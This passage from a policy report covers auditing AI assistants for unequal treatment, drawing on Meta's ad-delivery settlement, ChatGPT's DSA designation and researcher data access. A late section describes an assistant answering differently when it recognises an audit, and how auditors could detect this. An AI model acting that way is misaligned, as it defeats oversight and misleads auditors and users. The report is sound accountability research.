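Meta's voluntary measures were less effective. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, announced that Meta had extended the system to US employment and credit adverts in October, beyond what the settlement required. Black users received 43–44% of the hair product advert's impressions when the researchers declared it as housing, but 55–60% when they declared it as employment or credit, close to the 60–65% without the system. This was one advert tested on three audiences, but the difference is large.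 Meta has a legal target only for housing, and the researchers recommend that it publish its targets for employment and credit.

The evaluation also criticizes the official review, in which Guidehouse ran no test adverts, received no information about costs, and depended on Meta's totals. The settlement did let Guidehouse request anything necessary to verify the agreed targets, and take a refusal as far as the court. But verifying a share of impressions does not require costs or numbers of people, so the narrow targets constrained the review as much as the lack of access did.

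The two accounts of the noise differ. Imana and colleagues write that Meta did not share epsilon with the reviewer, while Guidehouse reports that Meta's January 2023 agreement with the Justice Department defines the noise parameters. Meta's public documentation of the system doesn't give epsilon's value, so outsiders can't calculate how much of a discrepancy the noise might explain.

Meta argues that the system makes the audience of an advert more like the audience the advertiser selected, while protecting users' privacy. Austin cites Guidehouse's reports as confirmation. That account dates from 2023, before the findings about costs and levelling down, so it doesn't address them.

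### When the oversight ended

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that the court would oversee Meta's compliance through 27 June 2026. The settlement allowed the two sides to ask the court for changes, but neither appears to have announced an extension or said what would happen to the system after that date. The Justice Department's public page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The department last updated the page in January 2025.

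The results for employment and credit suggest that the same technology does much less when no binding target applies. Meta may still be running the system as before, but these results are a reason not to assume so. An agreement with a provider of assistants would need to specify who keeps measuring after it expires and whether the figures will be public.

### From adverts to answers

Meta's variance formula works because a person either sees an advert or doesn't. Some answers from assistants can be treated the same way, because they either include a particular item or don't. If equal numbers of men and women ask for a credit card recommendation, and 40% of one card's appearances are in answers to men and 60% in answers to women, the variance for that card is 0.1. Auditors could therefore apply the formula to lists of cards, neighbourhoods or employers.

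Most answers would need scores for several qualities. A provider that had to equalize only refusals could meet the target while one group received vaguer or less accurate advice. An agreement would have to name the qualities that matter for each kind of request and set a limit for each quality.

Meta's benchmark, the eligible audience for an advert, also has no equivalent for an assistant, because Facebook chooses who sees an advert while an assistant answers whoever asks. An audit would instead have to compare answers to the same request, either by asking set questions or by replaying requests.

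Levelling down is an even greater risk with assistants than with advertising, because a provider loses little by refusing requests. The provider could close a gap by refusing the better-served group more often. A sensible rule would limit the gap and prevent the overall refusal rate from rising.

Coverage is a measure worth copying from advertising audits, because an average can hide a few bad cases. A provider could report the share of tasks in which the gap between groups stays below a limit. With the 66 tasks in OpenAI's 2024 study, a 95% target would allow three to fail. Those three could affect a large share of users if they were among the most common tasks, so the provider should also report what share of requests involve failing tasks. The report should count people as well as answers, so that one heavy user doesn't get as much weight as a hundred others.

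The hardest part of advertising audits to reproduce for AI assistants is paying to run a test on real users. For $20, anyone could have Meta show an advert to people with years of history on its platform and get back a breakdown of the audience, without seeing anyone's profile. The researchers bought adverts as ordinary customers, so Meta had no obvious reason to treat theirs differently. Someone who pays for an assistant, however, gets answers only for their own account.

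A provider could offer something similar. An auditor would submit a question, and the provider would put it to the assistant using the memories of a random sample of users who had agreed to take part. The auditor would receive noisy totals for each group, and the provider would save nothing to the users' histories. This would avoid the need for invented users, who lack a realistic past, but the provider would know which questions came from auditors and could treat them differently. Auditors could check for this by comparing the results with those from ordinary volunteers' accounts.

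The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in housing based on race, color, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, so the Justice Department didn't have to argue that a skewed audience for housing adverts mattered. No comparable US law requires an assistant to answer everybody's questions equally well. The precedent is most useful where an assistant recommends homes, jobs or credit, although how the existing rules apply to chatbots is unsettled.

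Users could also have more control. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends that platforms ask people which adverts about economic opportunities they want, instead of deciding for them what is relevant. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off relevance ranking for housing, job and credit adverts while keeping it for everything else. An assistant could similarly let users choose to have it ignore memories when it answers questions on those subjects. They would then have to mention any fact that should affect the advice, such as a budget or a need for wheelchair access.

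## Legal access to provider data and checks on a provider's figures

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to get this status (Stanciuc, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026). Unlike Meta's court supervision, which had a fixed end date, these duties will apply for as long as ChatGPT has enough users.

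OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. The table below draws on two accounts of what the company now has to do: Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

| Duty | What OpenAI must do | Use in an audit of differential treatment |
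|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess and reduce risks, including risks to fundamental rights | Could reveal whether and how OpenAI tests for discrimination |
| Independent audit | Have an outside firm check its compliance every year | Could verify OpenAI's own tests |
| Vetted access, Article 40(4) | Give approved researchers non-public data | Could supply statistics on real users |
| Public data, Article 40(12) | Let a wider group of researchers use publicly accessible data | Limited, because conversations are private |
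| Advert repository | Publish each advert with its advertiser, targeting and reach | Covers adverts but not answers |

The repository will be useful because ChatGPT began showing adverts in Europe in August 2026. According to PPC Land, OpenAI initially selects them by conversation topic, the user's general location and device type. If men and women ask about different things, adverts selected by topic alone can still reach mostly one sex. The repository doesn't have to list the sex or race of the people an advert reached, so outsiders would need paired adverts to measure such differences.

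OpenAI will choose and pay its auditor, as Meta did with Guidehouse. Outsiders will also have to wait for the results. The first platforms were designated under the DSA in April 2023 and published their first audit reports in late November 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first report would appear in spring 2028.

The Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI four months from notification to meet the duties, "i.e. by January 2027". News reports disagree about the date. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, PPC Land gave the end of December, and Stanciuc's article gave both the end of November and a period of four months. The end of November is only three months after the designation, so it must be a mistake.

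### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it converses with users and also searches the web. Its announcement doesn't state how far the duties extend beyond search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives an example from local elections: the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to list the candidates, but may not when they discuss whom to vote for.

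There is a precedent for the narrow reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. But Article 34 of the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. The Commission also expects to gain powers to investigate "any related system" where applicable.

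ChatGPT's memory strengthens the case for a broad reading. ChatGPT may use remembered details to write its search queries, so nobody can fully assess the risks of its search function without examining its memory. The narrow reading would also make an odd distinction between answers that used search and answers that didn't. Suppose two users ask which credit card to get, and ChatGPT searches the web for one but answers the other from its training. The DSA would cover only the first answer, even though an auditor needs to explain why the two differ.

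Designating ChatGPT as a platform would have caused a different problem, because platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users post. Stan argues that applying it to a chatbot would imply that the model's output is somebody else's content. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, Joan Barata of Católica University in Porto argued in 2025 that ChatGPT didn't seem to be any of the three kinds of intermediary that the DSA regulates. OpenAI could raise similar arguments if the Commission asks about ordinary chat, and a court might have to decide.

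### What researchers may request

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the rules for vetted access. They were written mainly with social media in mind, but much of the data they mention would be useful for auditing an assistant. This includes users' profiles, the content that individuals saw, the data a company uses to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives a new feature to only some users.

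A/B test results may be the most valuable data to request. If OpenAI gave a new memory system to a random half of a group of users, any later difference between the halves beyond chance would be an effect of that system. Researchers could ask for refusal rates in both halves, broken down by age or language, without requesting any conversations. An A/B test of memory as a whole can't isolate the effect of one remembered fact, such as a user's religion, but outsiders have no other way to get data from a randomised experiment on people with years of history with the assistant.

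The regulator can require researchers to work with the data in a secure processing environment, run by the company or a third party, instead of receiving copies. Companies can't restrict which analysis software researchers use unless the terms of access allow it, so a research team could in principle bring its own model judge. A company can't refuse a request just because the data is commercially sensitive, but it can ask for stricter security.

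A researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. For ChatGPT that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, whose page *Vetted Researcher Data Access* describes both routes under Article 40. The researcher has to show that the data is necessary for studying a systemic risk, meaning one of the kinds of risk to society listed in the law. Non-discrimination is among the rights the law protects, so differential treatment should qualify.

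### How access has worked so far

AlgorithmWatch, the non-profit behind the German search plug-in, first applied on 17 February 2024, the day the access rules were supposed to take effect. It wanted data on the use of chatbots before the European Parliament elections. The detailed rules came 20 months later.

When they did, AlgorithmWatch applied again, this time about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. According to *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, AlgorithmWatch asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary. It sent the request to the German coordinator and announced it on its press page on 30 October 2025.

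AlgorithmWatch probably did not yet have vetted access for this investigation in September 2026, although Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that month that it was already using it. Twelve days after they wrote, regulators had not yet approved any application under Article 40(4), according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns 2026) on a conference talk given that day by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute.

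By the end of 2025, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight data access requests that the German coordinator received, according to PPC Land. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported 49 applications across the EU by 19 May 2026. That month, a Commission official confirmed that no researcher had obtained access, as Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

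In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their three-person team from two Dutch universities applied unsuccessfully for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the access procedure. The team applied on the day the portal opened and received a rejection from Ireland about 80 working days later.

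The application failed on at least five of seven criteria. The regulator found that the team had not proved its members' status as researchers, its independence from commercial interests or the security of its systems. The regulator also found that the team had not justified the amount of data and the time period it asked for, or explained what it would publish. Some of these failures had little to do with the research. For example, the applicants were full-time employees of the two universities, but the documents that proved it weren't in an official language of the authority making the decision.

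Goanta and Iamnitchi don't blame the regulator. They applied before much of the official guidance existed, and they now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They also accept that researchers should have to meet a heavy burden of proof to get access to such sensitive data. But a university with few lawyers will find that burden much harder to meet, however good its research is.

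A request for noisy totals from ChatGPT should have a better chance of succeeding than a request for conversations, because it is easier to justify as necessary and poses less risk to users.

Public data is easier to obtain, but companies handle requests very differently. Bruns reports in notes on another talk that X rejected about three quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three quarters. The Commission can enforce these duties, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included failures in its advert repository. But enforcement is slow. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and first fined it, for a poor risk assessment, two years later.

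### Sensitive data and government demands

An audit of group gaps needs to know users' groups, and EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process data about race, religion, health, politics or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The EU's AI Act originally created an exception for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that they could detect and correct bias. An amendment in force since July 2026 extends it to other AI systems, which should include general-purpose assistants. (The amendment belongs to the same package as the proposal to restrict access requests, but that proposal is not yet law.)

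A provider can use the exception only if other data, such as artificial records, wouldn't be enough. It must limit who can see the sensitive data, keep it from being passed to others, and delete it once the bias is corrected. A provider could therefore use the exception for a design like LinkedIn's, in which two internal teams each hold half of the information. Copying Airbnb would be harder because its outside partner labels guests by perceived race. The exception permits a provider to look for bias but doesn't require it to.

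The US has no general law like the DSA, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents and testimony. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC sought material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. Nothing made public so far suggests that the FTC is asking about differential treatment.

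The FTC could still help with audits, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a provider advertised that its assistant treats everyone equally while its own tests found otherwise, the claim might be deceptive. But a provider can avoid the risk of a deception case by publishing no figures. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power on seven companies whose chatbots act as companions. It could use a similar order to get refusal rates from every large provider for the same set of names.

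### Test accounts and terms of service

Researchers who can't get a provider's data can still use simulated users, but providers' terms often forbid automated use. In the US, breaking such terms is less risky than it once seemed. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers who planned to test job websites for discrimination using invented accounts, a federal judge in Washington, D.C. held that merely violating a website's terms would not be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

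The ruling doesn't stop a company from closing accounts or suing for breach of contract. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts from volunteers' browsers. It said it was protecting users' privacy, although the volunteers had installed the researchers' software themselves. Someone auditing an AI assistant could likewise lose hundreds of accounts halfway through a study.

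*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test systems in good faith and follow rules on privacy and the disclosure of faults. Companies would let independent bodies such as universities help decide who qualifies. Providers worry that people who misuse an assistant will claim to be doing research. Independent vetting is a reasonable answer, as is limiting the protection to conduct that an honest study needs.

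Registering test accounts with the provider would defeat the purpose of an audit of differential treatment, because the provider would know which accounts were tests. A regulator or university could instead hold a sealed list of the accounts. If the provider suspended one, the researcher could use the list to prove that it was already part of an approved study.

### Twenty million conversations

A US copyright case has already forced OpenAI to hand over more conversations than any auditor has requested. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve chat records it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. That November she ordered it to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to the news organisations suing it. District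 judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search them and hand over only the relevant ones. The news organisations wanted the whole sample because even conversations that reproduced no articles could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. The judges considered users' privacy sufficiently protected because identifying details were removed, the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of stored conversations, and a court order restricted who could read it.

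These protections are weaker than those an audit could use. If personal data was as common as in the donated ChatGPT histories, about 7 million of the 20 million conversations contained some before OpenAI cleaned them. Cleaning does not necessarily make a conversation anonymous, and unlike the donors, these users had not agreed to share their conversations.

An audit of refusals requires only totals, whereas a copyright case may require lawyers to read the exact text a chatbot wrote. A court or regulator could therefore order the provider to calculate the totals and could appoint a reviewer, as in Meta's settlement. If no system for this exists when a dispute begins, a judge may have to order the provider to hand over the raw records. Building the system in advance would also protect users in later cases.

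### Accurate noise, missing people

Totals expose much less than conversations, but they are harder for outsiders to check. The same problem has come up in EU competition law. From January 2027, search engines that receive Google's search data must pass external audits. In *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, Rijo (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo, a Google rival, objects that nobody will audit Google's own figures on costs and filtering.

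Privacy-protected figures can be badly wrong, as they were in a dataset Facebook gave academics in 2020. The dataset covered about 38 million links shared on Facebook and counted how many users had seen, clicked or shared each one, broken down by traits such as age, sex and country, and for Americans also by estimated political leaning. Facebook added differentially private noise to the counts and documented how much, so that researchers could allow for it.

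In September 2021, Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given researchers left out about half of its US users. The dataset included only users whose political leaning Facebook had estimated. Researchers had been using the data for more than a year when Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the mistake by comparing the dataset with a separate report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content.

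Suppose the included and missing halves of users saw the same number of links, but political news made up 10% of what the included users saw and 2% of what the missing users saw. The true share would be 6%, but the dataset would show 10%. Noise on millions of views would hardly change either figure, so researchers who carefully allowed for it would still have estimated the share at about 10%.

Facebook blamed a technical error, and there is no need to suspect anything worse. A provider auditing its assistant could easily make the same mistake by dropping everyone whose group it can't estimate. Those users may have unusual names or short histories, which may also lead the assistant to treat them differently.

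### Checking the figures from outside

An auditor can test for missing records with planted accounts. It opens ordinary accounts, asks questions and keeps every answer, so it knows exactly what the provider's records should contain. Suppose it collects 200 refusals from 200 accounts in a small category, such as medical questions in Maltese during one week. The provider later publishes a count of refusals for that category with Laplace noise at ε = 1. Whatever happened to real users, the true count should be at least 200. The chance that noise alone would bring the published figure below 190 is

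½ × e^(−10) ≈ 0.00002, or about 1 in 44,000

A published count of 150 would therefore be strong evidence that the provider had lost conversations or failed to recognise refusals. At ε = 0.1, the auditor would need a count below 100 to be equally confident. The noise would hide a single planted account.

Refusals given to real users can hide missing records. If 60 real users also got refusals and the provider lost a fifth of all the records, the reported total would be 208 instead of 260 and would still pass the test. To detect the loss, the auditor could plant accounts only in randomly chosen weeks. The counts should be 200 higher, on average, in those weeks than in the others, but in this example they would be only 160 higher.

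Planted accounts can also test the model judge. Suppose the auditor collects 200 refusals in American English and 200 in Indian English. The faulty judge described earlier recognised 90% of refusals in American English and 60% in Indian English, so the published counts would rise by only about 180 and 120. The auditor would find the fault without reading anybody else's conversations.

A shortfall can be innocent, because a provider may exclude accounts that look automated. The provider should publish its exclusion rules beforehand and report how many accounts each rule removed. The auditor should disclose its own accounts afterwards so the provider can subtract them from the final figures.

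Researchers can use donated chat histories to check the provider's figures against real use. With the donors' consent, the provider could run its analysis on the conversations of the 300 people whose exports the researchers hold. Sampling error wouldn't matter, because both sides would be counting the same conversations, and the provider wouldn't need to add noise to protect privacy, because the researchers already have the text. If both sides use the same judge and settings, their refusal rates should be nearly identical, though chats that donors deleted before exporting could cause small differences.

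A simpler version would have caught Facebook's error. If 20 randomly chosen American users could have checked whether the dataset included them, the chance that it included all 20 would have been about one in a million. But a provider that knows who the donors are can take special care with their records, so planted accounts are still useful alongside donations.

Attested code would complement these checks, because without it a provider could include every planted account and still alter the final percentages.

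An outside auditor can rerun the judge without seeing private conversations if the provider publishes the assistant's answers to a set of public prompts, along with the judge's instructions and scores. Outsiders could then check the scores, try a different judge, and have people from each group rate a sample of the answers. If the judge is a downloadable model, anyone can repeat this years later, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

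### If a service recognises the test

A service that can recognise test traffic could treat it differently from ordinary traffic. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software detected the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. A provider might do something similar on purpose, but it could also happen by accident, for example if the provider runs official audits on a newer version of the assistant or if the model responds differently to questions that look like tests.

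Auditors can use a fixed set of questions to measure whether an assistant answers differently in an official test than in ordinary use. The provider runs the questions under the official procedure, and the auditor asks the same questions through ordinary-looking accounts with the same settings. Suppose each side collects 2,000 independent answers, and the assistant refuses 2% of the questions in the official run and 4% in the accounts. The difference is about 3.7 standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the provider has to account for it.

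The comparison works only if the accounts don't stand out. An auditor who sends 2,000 identical questions in an afternoon from one university's network has probably revealed the test. Volunteers could each ask a few of the questions over several weeks, mixed in with their normal use, but the assistant's memory of each volunteer would affect the answers. They would need to switch memory off for those questions, and memory would also have to be off in the official run.

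Agreement between the two runs is reassuring only about the fixed questions, so the auditor needs to keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

### Letting auditors query the system

After comparing job adverts on Facebook and LinkedIn, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann proposed a more cooperative kind of audit, which they call platform-supported auditing, in *Having Your Privacy Cake and Eating It Too* (2023). It concerns social media, where software called a relevance estimator scores how well each post or advert suits each user.

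The auditor submits content and chooses an audience. The platform calculates the content's relevance score for every user in that audience, without showing them the content. It groups the scores by a trait such as sex, adds differentially private noise, and returns only the distribution of scores for each group. The auditor can then submit a second item, such as an advert for a job that requires the same qualifications, and compare the results.

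This lets outsiders see how the platform assesses real users without seeing any user's record. It also separates the software's decisions from the effects of competing advertisers, which previously took several years of experiments with bought adverts. For one measure of fairness, the researchers calculated that the noise would typically quadruple the number of users an audit needs, and at most multiply it by 6.34. That increase is small for a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

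The similar service suggested earlier would put an auditor's question to the assistant with consenting users' memories. An assistant has no relevance score, so a judge would have to score the answers. As in the credit card study, a gap in scores between men's and women's accounts would not show which cue caused it. To find out, the provider could ask each question twice per account, changing only the stated gender or removing a single memory the second time.

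Providers may object that repeated queries would expose their methods, and enough carefully chosen questions could help a competitor imitate a system. But anyone can already ask an assistant questions, and totals by group reveal much less about how it works than full answers do. Limiting the number of queries, which privacy requires anyway, would reduce the risk further.

If every query covered the same users, a combined limit of ε = 1 would leave only 0.01 for each of a hundred queries. Drawing different users each time would let each query use the full ε of 1. With 10 million consenting users, a provider could answer a hundred queries a year on 100,000 people each, and nobody would contribute to more than one. For two equal groups with refusal rates around 2%, the measured gap would have privacy noise of 0.004 percentage points and sampling error of 0.09. A regulator could decide who gets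 the hundred queries, so that the provider couldn't reserve them for friendly auditors.

A harder objection is that the provider still runs the calculation, so it could answer audit queries with a more careful version of the assistant or report false totals. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann's noise protects users but doesn't prevent this. Planted accounts would also help if some of them joined the pool of consenting users and the auditor queried groups in which they made up a large share. The threat of a fine would help too, since giving a regulator a false figure is more serious than putting an optimistic one in a press release.

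EU law may already let researchers request such a system. The Commission's rules on vetted access allow methods "to be set up or facilitated by the data provider", which could include a service that answers auditors' queries. OpenAI could reply that Article 40 covers only data it already holds, and that answers to new queries don't yet exist. The rules treat the non-existence of data as a possible reason for not supplying it. Researchers would have a stronger claim to the results of tests that OpenAI has already run, including any replays with different names.
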